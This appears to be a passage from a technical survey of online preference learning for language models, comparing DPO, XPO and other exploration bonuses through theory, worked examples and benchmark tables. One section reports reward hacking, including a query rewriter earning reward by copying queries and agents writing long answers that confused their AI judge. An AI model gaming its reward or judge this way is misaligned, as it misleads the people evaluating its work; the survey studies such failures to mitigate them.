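With β = 1 and losers drawn from the reference policy, this equals π_w, so the policy learns to imitate the winners. Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that DPO does not change the probability of a response that is absent from the data, but the theorem does not account for a neural network's shared weights.

These results are more compatible than they first appear. Pan and colleagues improved the preferred responses, which gave the model better text to imitate. In the high-quality dataset that failed for Tang and colleagues, both responses came from a strong policy, so neither could be compared with the starting model's own text. A useful offline dataset needs good responses and some connection to what the model currently writes.

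### Current practice

Developers of leading models had largely adopted online training by early 2025. Swamy and colleagues observe that the published recipes for the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use online reinforcement learning, and that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also used on-policy methods. GRPO, which became widely used after its success with R1, normally relies on passive exploration, so its popularity is evidence for online sampling but not for exploration bonuses.

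On-policy data also have drawbacks. Pan and colleagues, citing the 2024 report on the open model Tülu 3 and a later paper, warn that relying too heavily on such data can make training unstable and reduce performance. Mixing in other data is one response, but they consider it an open question when on-policy data help. Semi-online training makes generating responses more efficient, because the computers that do it can work in parallel without waiting for every update.

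The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference optimisation between offline training and full reinforcement learning. It describes the method as mainly reshaping behaviour the model already has, because the data are still limited to what the model produces. The skipped mathematics problems are an example of this limit.

### Separating sampling from exploration

In the main comparisons, the online and offline methods differ in ways besides whether training is online. For each comparison, the next table shows where the offline method's responses came from and who labelled the responses.

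| Study | Source of the fixed responses | Labels on fixed responses | Labels on new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | existing datasets | golden model | proxy model trained on the golden labels |
| Swamy and colleagues, main test | existing dataset | people | reward model trained on the human labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | existing dataset | golden reward model | preference model trained on the golden labels |
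| Kim and colleagues, summaries | starting model | reward model | the same reward model |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | starting model | reward model or answer checker | the same reward model or answer checker |

In the upper three rows, part of the gap may come from a separate model that labels new responses more reliably than an offline policy can infer preferences from the original pairs. In the lower two rows, the same labeller judged all the responses, so the gain comes from sampling responses from the policy as it trains. Those samples include any new responses the policy happens to discover, so these two studies cannot separate the effect of on-policy sampling from that of passive exploration.

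Tang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled data comes closest to separating the effect of the discovered responses from that of the data's timing. For small policies trained with IPO, supplying the discovered responses was mostly not enough to close the gap, which suggests that timing mattered. The responses explained more of the gap for larger policies and for the loss that imitates winning responses. Plain online sampling produced the measured gap without an exploration bonus, so a lack of deliberate exploration does not explain it. The experiment does not show whether a bonus would improve results further.

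An experiment could answer both questions with problems that have checkable answers, grouped by how often the starting model solves them. Suppose that training draws 16 responses to each problem. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, it will find at least one correct answer to 99.7% of these problems. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it will find one for only 0.16% of them. The experiment would compare four versions of DPO with the same β, reference policy, answer checker, and number of labels and updates:

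1. fixed responses from the starting model
2. fixed responses from the starting model, plus correct solutions to the rarely solved problems
3. on-policy responses without a bonus
4. on-policy responses with a bonus.

If the benefit of on-policy sampling comes from its timing, version 3 should beat version 1 even on problems the starting model often solves, where the fixed data already contain correct answers. If deliberate exploration matters, version 4 should beat version 3 mainly on problems the starting model rarely solves. Version 2 tests whether the obstacle on those problems is finding correct answers. If the policy still fails on similar new problems after training on correct solutions, a bonus that only leads it to such solutions is unlikely to help.

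## Whether the assumptions of the guarantees hold for language models

The proofs for optimistic methods assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss after every comparison, that it searches a policy class containing the optimal policy, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. No language model training run meets all of these conditions. When a condition fails, some guarantees weaken gradually, while others become uninformative.

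### Minimising the XPO objective

The DPO loss is easy to minimise for linear softmax policies. These have the form that Kim and colleagues use, with d features φ and d weights θ, except that β now divides the weights:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β)

The loss depends on θ only through the differences θ·φ(x,y₁) − θ·φ(x,y₂), and it is convex, so every downhill path leads to the global minimum. XPO adds α times the log-probability of each comparison response y′:

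log π_θ(y′|x) = log π_ref(y′|x) + θ·φ(x,y′)/β − log Z_θ(x)

The normalising term log Z_θ is convex in θ, so subtracting it makes the bonus concave, and the sum of a convex and a concave function can have many local minima. The curvature of log Z_θ is the variance of the features under π_θ divided by β². XPO's theorem sets α proportional to β, so the curvature of the concave part of the objective can still grow like 1/β, while that of the DPO loss doesn't depend on β. Xie and colleagues note that the objective is convex once β is at least about R_max, and they expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. XPO's theoretical advantage over online DPO is also largest when β is small.

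The two-response problem shows how this can affect gradient training. Suppose all the data so far are pairs of identical copies of b, so that only the bonus distinguishes the policies, and let θ be the reward advantage of a over b that the policy implies. The slope of log π_θ(b) with respect to θ is then −π_θ(a)/β. At β = 0.02, its size is about 0.1 at π_ref and 50 at π*, a ratio of 518. At β = 0.01, the ratio is 268,000. These are the density ratios of π* to π_ref at a, the better response. An exact minimiser goes straight to π*, but gradient training starts with a very small gradient, when exploration matters most, and shifts probability to a slowly because a is so rare.

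### Few labels, many samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the labels separately from the responses the learner has to generate. The learner can draw responses only from π_ref in the weaker version of their framework, and from any linear softmax policy in the stronger version. Each draw also reveals the features of the response. The labels are numerical rewards, though the main algorithms extend to comparisons.

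Let C be the largest density ratio of π* to π_ref. For rewards with a range of 1, they prove that any algorithm in the stronger model either needs labels for at least an eighth of all possible responses, or must generate a number of samples of order

min( exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C )

The proof uses a problem in which only one of many responses is good and the learner doesn't know which. A policy is unlikely to produce that response unless θ points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search over directions, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or sample from π_ref until the good response appears, which takes about C draws. The bound does not apply to the two-response problem because its class contains only two policies, and the learner can try both.

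With β = 0.1 and 1,000 features, the bound is at most about 150 samples, which is not an obstacle. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, it can reach 70 billion if C is at least that large. In the worst case, efficient computation therefore requires a reference policy with good coverage, even though XPO's theorem shows that learning from few labels does not.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows how both costs can be close to what the theory allows. It has two phases.

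1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from π_ref. Request labels only when the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that the labelled pairs hardly cover, then move to the next prompt.
2. Repeatedly fit a reward function to all the labels, draw one response from a policy based on it and one from π_ref, and label both.

The first phase needs few labels because d features have only d independent directions. Once the labelled pairs cover those directions, the algorithm can predict the reward of a response with familiar features and discard the response without requesting a label. If a response with unusual features has probability 1 in 100,000 under π_ref, the learner needs about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it, but may need only a few dozen labels along the way.

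In the second phase, the algorithm sets the estimated reward difference to zero wherever the first phase left it too uncertain. This keeps the policy close enough to π_ref for rejection sampling, which draws responses from π_ref and accepts each with a probability that grows with its estimated reward. The algorithm explores by choosing which responses to label and needs no optimistic bonus.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the costs for an error of ε no larger than β are

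- labels: R_max² · d² / (β · ε)
- samples: C · (R_max/β)² · (number of labels)²

For R_max = 1, ten features and β = ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 10,000 labels for any C. The second gives 10¹³ samples if C is 1,000 and 10¹⁶ if C is a million. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the other factors in the sample count can be reduced. The learned policy also needs about C draws from π_ref for each answer. A developer could train an ordinary model to imitate its answers, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

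XPO cannot match both this number of labels and this running time in the worst case. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if it requests labels only for responses drawn from policies in the class. Online DPO, XPO and VPO are proper, as is any other method that picks its next policy by minimising a loss over the class. Foster and colleagues prove that no proper algorithm can keep both its number of labels and its running time low, even if the running time may be polynomial in exp(1/β). The proof translates a logic problem into features, so that a policy almost always gives a useless response unless its weights encode a nearly optimal solution. It relies on the randomised exponential time hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomised algorithms.

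The hardness result concerns features designed to be difficult, and a trained network's features may be much easier to work with. SpannerSampling's guarantee applies only to linear softmax policies, which can describe a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

Exploring token by token can greatly reduce the number of samples the search needs. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of the right token at each of 100 steps, the density ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for the whole response but only 2 at each step. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose number of samples depends on the ratio per step. It requires the optimal policy to be a linear softmax at every step, which rewards that are linear in the features don't guarantee. A step can also be a longer unit, such as a lemma in a proof.

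The value of saving labels depends on where they come from. Expert judgements are expensive enough that it is worth sampling many responses to need fewer of them. When a program checks answers in milliseconds, generating the responses takes most of the compute, so a method that reduces only the number of labels saves little.

### Realizability and deterministic text

XPO's guarantee requires the policy class to contain π*. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, calculate the cost of violating a similar assumption for a different optimistic method. Their learner receives numerical rewards between 0 and 1 and fits them with N candidate functions, none of which has to be correct. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best candidate. The algorithm is KL-UCB with ζ added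 to the exploration bonus, and its regret is at most of order

(1/β) · [ d · log(N·T) + T·ζ² ]

where d is the eluder dimension. With ζ = 0, this is the logarithmic bound of Zhao and colleagues. Otherwise the second term grows in proportion to T, so the guaranteed average shortfall levels off at about ζ²/β, up to a constant, however much data the learner collects.

For ζ = 0.1, that level is 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 0.02. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, ζ would have to be below about 0.03 in the first case and 0.014 in the second. The size of the term is plausible, because if the estimate is too high by ζ for one of two equally likely responses and too low by ζ for the other, the quadratic formula for small errors gives a shortfall of ζ²/(2β).

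The definition of ζ is a problem for language models because a reward model can be accurate on ordinary text but so wrong about one strange string that ζ is close to 1. That value can be far too pessimistic. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no policy the learner uses can give a response more than 22,000 times its reference probability. Misjudged strings with a combined reference probability of one in a billion would then appear at most about once in 45,000 responses. At β = 0.02 the factor is 5 × 10²¹, so a low probability under π_ref no longer guarantees that these strings are rare in the learner's responses. Hong and colleagues leave three extensions open: errors measured only on responses the policy produces, occasional very large errors, and learning from comparisons.

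The algorithm also requires ζ as an input, although Hong and colleagues say that a standard procedure can try several values and select among them. For tasks with H steps, the error term becomes H³·T·ζ²/β, where ζ is now the error at a single step. With T, ζ and β fixed, the term is 1,000 times larger for ten steps than for one.

XPO also assumes deterministic transitions, an assumption that holds for ordinary text generation but often fails for agents. When a model searches the web or talks to a user, its own tokens don't determine what it reads next. Xie and colleagues doubt that the DPO objective is suitable in such cases without changes.

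### When no single reward explains the labels

Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. No three rewards can reproduce these win rates. If the data contain many A–B and B–C pairs but hardly any A–C pairs, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward 1.39 higher than B's, and B a reward 1.39 higher than C's. It predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, but A actually wins only 20% of the time. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy for this fit almost always chooses A, so C wins 80% of its comparisons with that policy. Collecting more A–C pairs will change the fitted rewards, but some predictions will remain wrong.

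Combined preferences can form a cycle even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose one third of the labellers rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Lee and colleagues cite cycles and the diversity of human preferences as reasons to give up a single reward.

The target then becomes a Nash equilibrium, with regret measured against the strongest opponent. In the 80% example, the equilibrium is to choose each response a third of the time. Always choosing A has a regret of about 0.3 per round. The greedy and optimistic methods for general preferences have guarantees of this kind, but XPO doesn't, because its bonus depends on inferring the best achievable value from a reward. Xie and colleagues leave the extension to general preferences for future work.

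Switching to an equilibrium doesn't resolve disagreement between labellers. Suppose 60% of them strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. Their pooled labels are indistinguishable from those of a population in which everyone slightly prefers A. The Bradley-Terry reward difference is 0.41, and with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 98% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives A 73% of the time at the same β, but only because win rates cover a smaller range than rewards. As β shrinks, the equilibrium policy also gives almost everyone the majority's answer. This counts as success under either definition of regret, because the labels don't record who preferred what.

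### When the labeller can be fooled

Regret is defined by the reward function that generates the preference labels. If a reward model supplies the labels, a policy with low regret is nearly optimal under that model's rewards, even if some of those rewards are wrong.

In the two-response problem at β = 0.02, suppose the labeller mistakenly gives response a reward 1 when its true reward is 0, and correctly gives b reward ½. XPO usually finds a in the second round and then produces it almost every time. Its regret under the labeller's rewards is low, as the theorem guarantees, but its true average reward falls from ½ to nearly 0. Online DPO can stay with b for 260 rounds, because it explores passively. That slowness makes it inefficient, but here it also protects it from the labeller's error.

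Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how directly optimism and protection against such errors conflict. They treat the reward of each response as uncertain and ask which single number should replace it in the KL-regularised objective. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the answers are

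- optimistic: μ + σ²/(2β)
- pessimistic: μ − σ²/(2β)

Suppose a familiar response has μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the optimistic values are 1.05 and 1.75, so the learner prefers the unfamiliar response. The pessimistic values are 0.95 and −0.75, which reverses the preference. A smaller β widens the difference between the two approaches. Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic version against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, but report no experiments.

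The two kinds of caution could in principle coexist, because they concern different uncertainties. Optimism is useful when the learner doesn't know what the labeller will say, since the next label will reveal it. If the labeller itself may be wrong, asking it again doesn't help. A learner could explore responses with unpredictable labels and still discount those on which several independent labellers disagree. The discount would miss errors that all the labellers share. It would also be noisy, since Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance estimated from five reward models has a typical relative error of about 71%.

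No published experiment appears to compare the same online method with and without an optimistic bonus when the labeller has known exploitable errors. The closest evidence is in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which reverses a common exploration signal. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and the network's prediction error is large on unusual ones. Curiosity methods reward this error as a sign of novelty, but Yu and colleagues subtract it from the reward model's score.

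The idea was tested without training the policy. Llama 3.2 3B generated up to 512 answers to each problem, and only the highest-scoring answer counted. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first with the best number of answers for each method and then with all 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
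| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

With a fixed reward model, many of the high-scoring unusual answers were wrong, and penalising unusual answers helped. On two of the three sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model, which suggests that this reward model scored answers poorly there. A novelty bonus would encourage the answers that caused this problem. But Yu and colleagues didn't test such a bonus, and a model trained with correct new labels might learn to reject those answers.

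Other results are mixed. *SAGE* (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and found that it earned high rewards by copying the original query. A penalty for copying, along with prompts that encouraged alternatives, countered this. The exploit was the model's most obvious behaviour, so exploration led away from it. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) describes agents that learned to write long answers that confused the language model judging them. Agents trained with a method that explored more did this less often, but the method also penalised undesirable behaviour directly, so the cause is unclear. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preference labels to correct a faulty reward function, and its method sometimes performed worse with an explicit exploration term than without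 one. None of these exploration methods is an optimistic bonus like the one in XPO.

Whether exploration helps probably depends on how often the policy already uses the exploit, because exploration can lead the policy away from an exploit it already uses or towards one it would otherwise rarely produce. Tang and colleagues found that online training overoptimises even without a bonus, so a labeller's errors are a practical concern with or without one.

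### Three batches instead of thousands of updates

Because updating a language model takes a lot of compute, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) studies iterative learning with large batches. The experiment in the XPO preprint used three such batches. If three batches have equal size and training starts from π_ref, a third of all comparisons use π_ref itself. Regret then grows in proportion to T unless π_ref is already optimal, so this schedule cannot achieve √T or log T regret. The final model can still be good, but guaranteeing that requires a separate proof.

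Results for simpler problems show that few batches can be enough if the first ones are short. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) studies numerical rewards that are linear in d features, with a moderate number of possible actions. With M batches and randomly drawn contexts (the equivalent of prompts), the best achievable regret exceeds that of fully online learning by a factor of

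(T/d²)^(1/(2(2^M − 1)))

apart from logarithms. For a million rounds and ten features, the factor is 100 with one batch, 4.6 with two and 1.9 with three. The picture changes if an adversary chooses the contexts, since matching online learning then takes on the order of √T batches.

Batching is harder with general function classes. *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (2023) splits training into equal batches and counts those in which the new data clearly contradict the current fit. This count can be as high as d·log²T, where d is a measure of complexity similar to the eluder dimension. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 1,900, ignoring constants, so this type of proof gives no useful guarantee for training with three batches.

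Xiong and colleagues prove their guarantee directly for data collected in batches. For rewards linear in d features, about d·log d batches are enough, or 36 when d = 10. A smaller target error requires larger batches, but not more of them. Each batch either adds information about a poorly covered direction, which can happen only about d·log d times, or shows that the earlier data already cover what matters. The method requires choosing the second response in each pair to be as informative as possible, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network. A simpler version draws that response from the reference policy, but its guarantee requires an initial dataset with good coverage.

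Lee and colleagues analyse explore-then-commit, an even simpler schedule for general preferences. The learner collects one batch from a fixed distribution, fits the preferences, and uses the resulting policy from then on. Exploring for m rounds adds regret of order m. The squared error afterwards is of order 1/m, so the remaining rounds add about T/(βm). The two terms are equal when m is about √(T/β), which gives total regret of order √(T/β), leaving out factors that depend on the features. This is worse than the log²T regret of greedy sampling, but the policy is updated only once.

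The next table shows which schedules the proofs cover.

| Guarantee | Schedule in the proof | Three large batches |
|---|---|---|
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | large batches, with an extra error of order V_max·C_cov/T for T updates | allowed, but the extra error is about 0.67 for V_max = 1 and C_cov = 2 |
| Linear rewards with chosen comparisons (Xiong and colleagues) | about d·log d equal batches | too few for ten features |
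| SpannerSampling (Foster and colleagues) | first-phase labels can wait for one batch, then one update per round | covers only the first phase |
| KL-UCB with misspecification (Hong and colleagues) | one update per round | not covered |
| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | one update per round | not covered |
| On-policy DPO (Kim and colleagues) | a few batches, each at least of order C | covered |
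| Explore-then-commit (Lee and colleagues) | one batch and one update | covered |

Self-play for general preferences falls between these cases. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) allows the policy to stay fixed while the learner collects a batch, as long as the batch is smaller than order √T. With a million comparisons, the policy would then need roughly 1,000 updates or more.

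Only two guarantees in the table fully cover a schedule of three large batches, and both are for methods without an exploration bonus. XPO's theorem formally allows this schedule, but in the two-response problem its error term is larger than the shortfall of π_ref, even when coverability is only 2.

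## How much exploration bonuses have improved trained models

Most published tests of exploration bonuses compare iterative DPO with the same procedure plus a bonus, starting from a chat model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and using three large batches of comparisons labeled by another model. The bonus usually adds about 2 points to the final length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, though reported gains range from zero to just over 5 points.

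### Scores after three batches

Xie and colleagues tested XPO with the training pipeline of Dong and colleagues. They started from a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on written examples, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model chose between two responses to each prompt. After three batches, XPO scored 29.35% on AlpacaEval, compared with 27.33% for iterative DPO, and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9%. XPO was slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first batch. This fits the theory, because both methods start with responses from the same model and the bonus can improve the data only from the second batch on.

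Chen and colleagues also used a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, but took their labels from a reward model called GRM. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and iterative DPO. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* repeats this design with a new method, DEPO. DEPO uses the model's internal representations to estimate how well earlier comparisons cover each pair of responses, and aims to encourage exploration where coverage is poor.

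*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) tests SELM on Zephyr-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. PairRM, a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters, ranked each new response together with two existing ones from the UltraFeedback dataset, and training used the best and worst of the three. The researchers tuned the settings for DPO and reused them for SELM, so the DPO baseline was strong. Cen and colleagues tested VPO on the same Zephyr model, also with PairRM as the labeller, and took their DPO scores from the SELM experiment.

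The table gives AlpacaEval scores after the third batch, in percent.

| Bonus | Starting model | Labeller | Iterative DPO | With bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | preference model, 8B | 27.33 | 29.35 | +2.0 |
| XPO (Chen and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | GRM, 8B | 36.10 | 38.23 | +2.1 |
| SE-POPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | GRM, 8B | 36.10 | 40.12 | +4.0 |
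| DEPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | GRM, 8B | 36.14 | 41.56 | +5.4 |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | PairRM, 0.4B | 22.19 | 24.25 | +2.1 |
| SELM | Llama 3 8B Instruct | PairRM, 0.4B | 33.17 | 34.67 | +1.5 |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B-SFT | PairRM, 0.4B | 22.19 | 22.15 | 0.0 |

The VPO result is essentially null, although Cen and colleagues present it as a win over DPO. They highlight a score of 22.53%, which VPO reached after the first batch and did not improve on. They also tried two ways of ranking responses for VPO and reported the better one.

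Bai and colleagues report that COPO, which uses approximate counts of earlier responses, outperformed several online methods, again with Zephyr and Llama 3 models. Most of the evidence on chat therefore comes from two families of small models from 2023 and 2024.

Cen and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for 5,000 steps to summarise Reddit posts, updating it continuously instead of in three batches and using preference labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. In a direct comparison with online DPO, VPO won 44.7% of the time, lost 41.0% and tied the rest. Increasing the bonus tenfold changed these figures by only 0.3 points. The larger model also judged the final summaries. VPO's win rate fluctuated more during training than online DPO's, so the result may depend on when training stopped.

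### Differences between runs

Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a training run with a different random seed can change chat win rates by 3 to 4 points. In their experiment, XPO led by 2.0 points on one benchmark and 2.3 on the other, so a single run of each method is not enough to establish that the bonus helped.

The second XPO result in the table makes chance a less likely explanation for XPO's lead over DPO. Chen and colleagues found almost the same lead, although they were proposing a rival method and had no reason to favour XPO. But DPO scored 8.8 points higher in their experiment than in the original one, so the choice of labeller and other details of the setup mattered over four times as much as the bonus.

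SELM and VPO have almost the same bonus, and the Zephyr experiments used the same starting model, labeller and main settings, yet SELM scored 2.1 points higher than VPO. This gap is as large as SELM's lead over DPO, so it gives another measure of the uncertainty.

The DEPO paper gives a ± value for each main score, such as 41.56 ± 0.60, but does not explain what that value measures. Its baselines also closely match those of Chen and colleagues, with an XPO score of 38.23 in both papers and DPO scores that differ by 0.04. If separate runs can differ by several points, this match suggests that the two sets of baselines are not independent.

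DEPO's test of the bonus weight suggests that results vary more than the reported ± values indicate. On prompts like those used in training, the average reward was −1.94 with the usual weight and −2.36 for DPO, which has no bonus. With a tenth of the usual weight, the average was −3.89, although one would expect it to fall between the other two. Either runs vary a great deal or a weak bonus does harm. Doubling the usual weight also gave a worse result than DPO, at −3.54, so the reported gain depends on careful tuning.

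Exploration bonuses show no consistent advantage on other benchmarks. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, DPO's score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 77.8% after the first batch to 72.9% after the third, while XPO finished at 76.0%. DPO had no similar decline in the DEPO experiment, where it finished at 77.4% and XPO at 78.4%. DPO finished ahead of XPO on all four additional tests in Xie and colleagues' appendix, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues report that, of nine academic tests, SE-POPO was best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

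### Gains according to the training labeller

AlpacaEval uses a different judge from the one that labelled the training data. Chen and colleagues argue that such scores are of little use for evaluating a preference-learning method, because in practice the same people or model would usually judge responses during and after training. A high AlpacaEval score also does not imply greater overall ability, since their 8-billion-parameter model trained with SE-POPO scored 40.12%, slightly above the 39.30% scored by Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

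They therefore also measured win rates against the starting model, with the training reward model as the judge.

| Prompts | DPO, two batches | DPO, three batches | XPO, three batches | SE-POPO, three batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 66.6% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| From AlpacaEval | 87.1% | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |

On the preferred measure, SE-POPO's bonus added about 1 point, while a third batch of ordinary DPO added 4 to 6 points.

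Win rates above 90% leave little room for improvement, but the bonus also made only a small difference to average rewards. The DEPO paper lists the starting model's rewards as −5.54 on the training-like prompts and −7.92 on the AlpacaEval prompts. From those starting points, DPO gained 3.21 and 7.90 in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and SE-POPO gained 3.51 and 8.53. The bonus therefore increased the improvement by 8% to 9%.

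The gain on AlpacaEval was larger, at 4 points. SE-POPO's responses may generalise better to a new judge, they may have stylistic features that the AlpacaEval judge scores highly, or the difference may be noise. Human ratings could help distinguish these explanations, but AI models supplied both the labels and the chat scores for every result in the table of AlpacaEval scores.

### Longer responses

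AI judges often favour longer responses, so a bonus could raise scores by making a model more verbose. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the average response length on AlpacaEval was 2,257 after DPO, 2,346 after XPO and 2,358 after SE-POPO, so both bonuses made responses about 4% longer. The researchers attribute this to the form of the bonus, which lowers the log-probability of comparison responses and so favours longer text.

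Length probably does not explain most of the gain. DPO alone had already nearly doubled the average response length from the starting model's 1,182, and the length-controlled score corrects for at least part of the remaining difference. SELM's lead is harder to attribute to length, because its responses were slightly shorter than DPO's with Zephyr (1,694 compared with 1,717) and 1% longer with Llama 3.

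### What the experiments left out

The tested methods differ substantially from the ones in the proofs. In their XPO experiment, Xie and colleagues sampled both responses from the current policy, although they warn that this can stop the method from exploring. They set the bonus weight to 10⁻⁵ in the first batch, half that in the second and zero in the third, so the last round was ordinary DPO on data that earlier bonuses had influenced.

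Even the largest of these bonus weights is small. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the DPO loss adjusts the log-probability of each response with a weight of β/2 = 0.05, which is 5,000 times the largest bonus weight. The two weights become equal only when the policy already predicts a pair's winner with 99.99% confidence. A small weight is consistent with the theorem, in which the bonus shrinks as the data grow. The bonus could still matter, because it acts on a response's overall probability, while the DPO loss only compares the two responses. But a 2-point gain from such a small term needs confirmation from repeated runs.

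Chen and colleagues dropped the part of SE-POPO's bonus that needs fresh samples because generating them was too slow. They tried to estimate it by reweighting existing responses, but the weights were unstable and the results were very poor. Dropping this part may also explain the longer responses, since Chen and colleagues expect it to favour shorter ones.

SELM replaces the reference policy after every batch, which gradually weakens the KL penalty, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* acknowledges that its theoretical algorithm differs from the one in its experiments. In the summarisation test, VPO divides the weight of its bonus by the square root of the number of training steps, so by step 5,000 the bonus has 1/71 of its initial weight.

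DEPO has a more serious problem, which is that the term supposed to direct exploration has very little influence on most pairs. The method adds an uncertainty estimate, about 0.02 for a typical pair, to the policy's scaled log-ratio inside a sigmoid. The estimate comes from a frozen model, so it can affect training only by changing the sigmoid's slope, and adding 0.02 changes that slope by at most about 2%. As printed, the objective also rewards a higher probability for comparison responses, whereas SE-POPO's bonus rewards a lower one. This may be a misprint, but if the code follows the formula, DEPO's bonus has the opposite effect to SE-POPO's.

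The DEPO paper tries to measure whether bonuses lead to more varied comparisons. It represents each pair as a point in 512 dimensions and reports that the ten most important directions account for 69% of the variation with DPO, 62% with XPO and SE-POPO's bonus, and 59% with DEPO. It also reports that DEPO's data have an effective dimension equal to 81% of the maximum. The 59% and 81% figures are incompatible under the paper's own definitions, because if ten directions account for 59% of the variation, the effective dimension can be at most 29, or 6% of 512. The measurements are therefore weak evidence that the bonuses increased exploration.

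Another explanation for the gains is that the bonus simply makes the policy move further in each round. When the comparison responses come from the current policy, lowering their log-probability pushes the policy away from its current behaviour, while the DPO loss determines which changes fit the labels. A higher learning rate or a smaller β might have a similar effect. This explanation is less likely for the SELM experiment, which included a search for good DPO settings. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training, would test it directly.

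### Starting from rare successes

The theory predicts the largest benefit when the starting model rarely produces good responses, and the chat experiments are a poor test of this. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with three batches of ordinary DPO beat the starting model on 91.3% of AlpacaEval prompts, as judged by the reward model. The starting model therefore still gave the better response about once in 11 comparisons. Responses as good as the DPO model's were not rare, so passive exploration could find them easily. Much better responses may exist that none of the methods found.

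The closest test, also in the DEPO paper, uses programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, solved 3.8% of the medium problems and 6.9% of the hard ones on its first attempt. During training it wrote two programs for each problem, and the one that passed more test cases counted as the preferred one. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved after three rounds. The row for SE-POPO's bonus is for a version without the staged sampler.

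| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| SE-POPO's bonus | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DPO without a bonus nearly quadrupled the score on medium problems. The bonus used in XPO and SE-POPO added less than 1 point to DPO's result at every level of difficulty. DEPO added 4.9 points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones. This does not fit the prediction that exploration helps most where success is rarest, though the medium problems had a lower starting score than the hard ones. The results have no error estimates, and in a set of 100 hard problems, a 1-point gain would be a single problem.

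The labels also made exploration easier than in the theoretical worst cases. A program that passes three tests ranks above one that passes two, even if both are wrong, so the model can improve gradually before it finds a complete solution. In the lower bound for online DPO, the labels contain no useful information until the better response appears. The average success rate is also ambiguous, because a score of 3.8% could mean that the model has a small chance on each problem or that it reliably solves a few and never the rest.

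### A test that could settle the question

The experiment proposed earlier, which groups checkable problems by how often the starting model solves them, would also be a good way to test bonuses. For this test, the checker should give no partial credit, and the starting success rates should range from about 30% down to 1 in 1,000 or less. The bonus should stay on throughout training, and the comparison responses should come from a source that the theory supports, such as the previous policy in Li and Yan's method.

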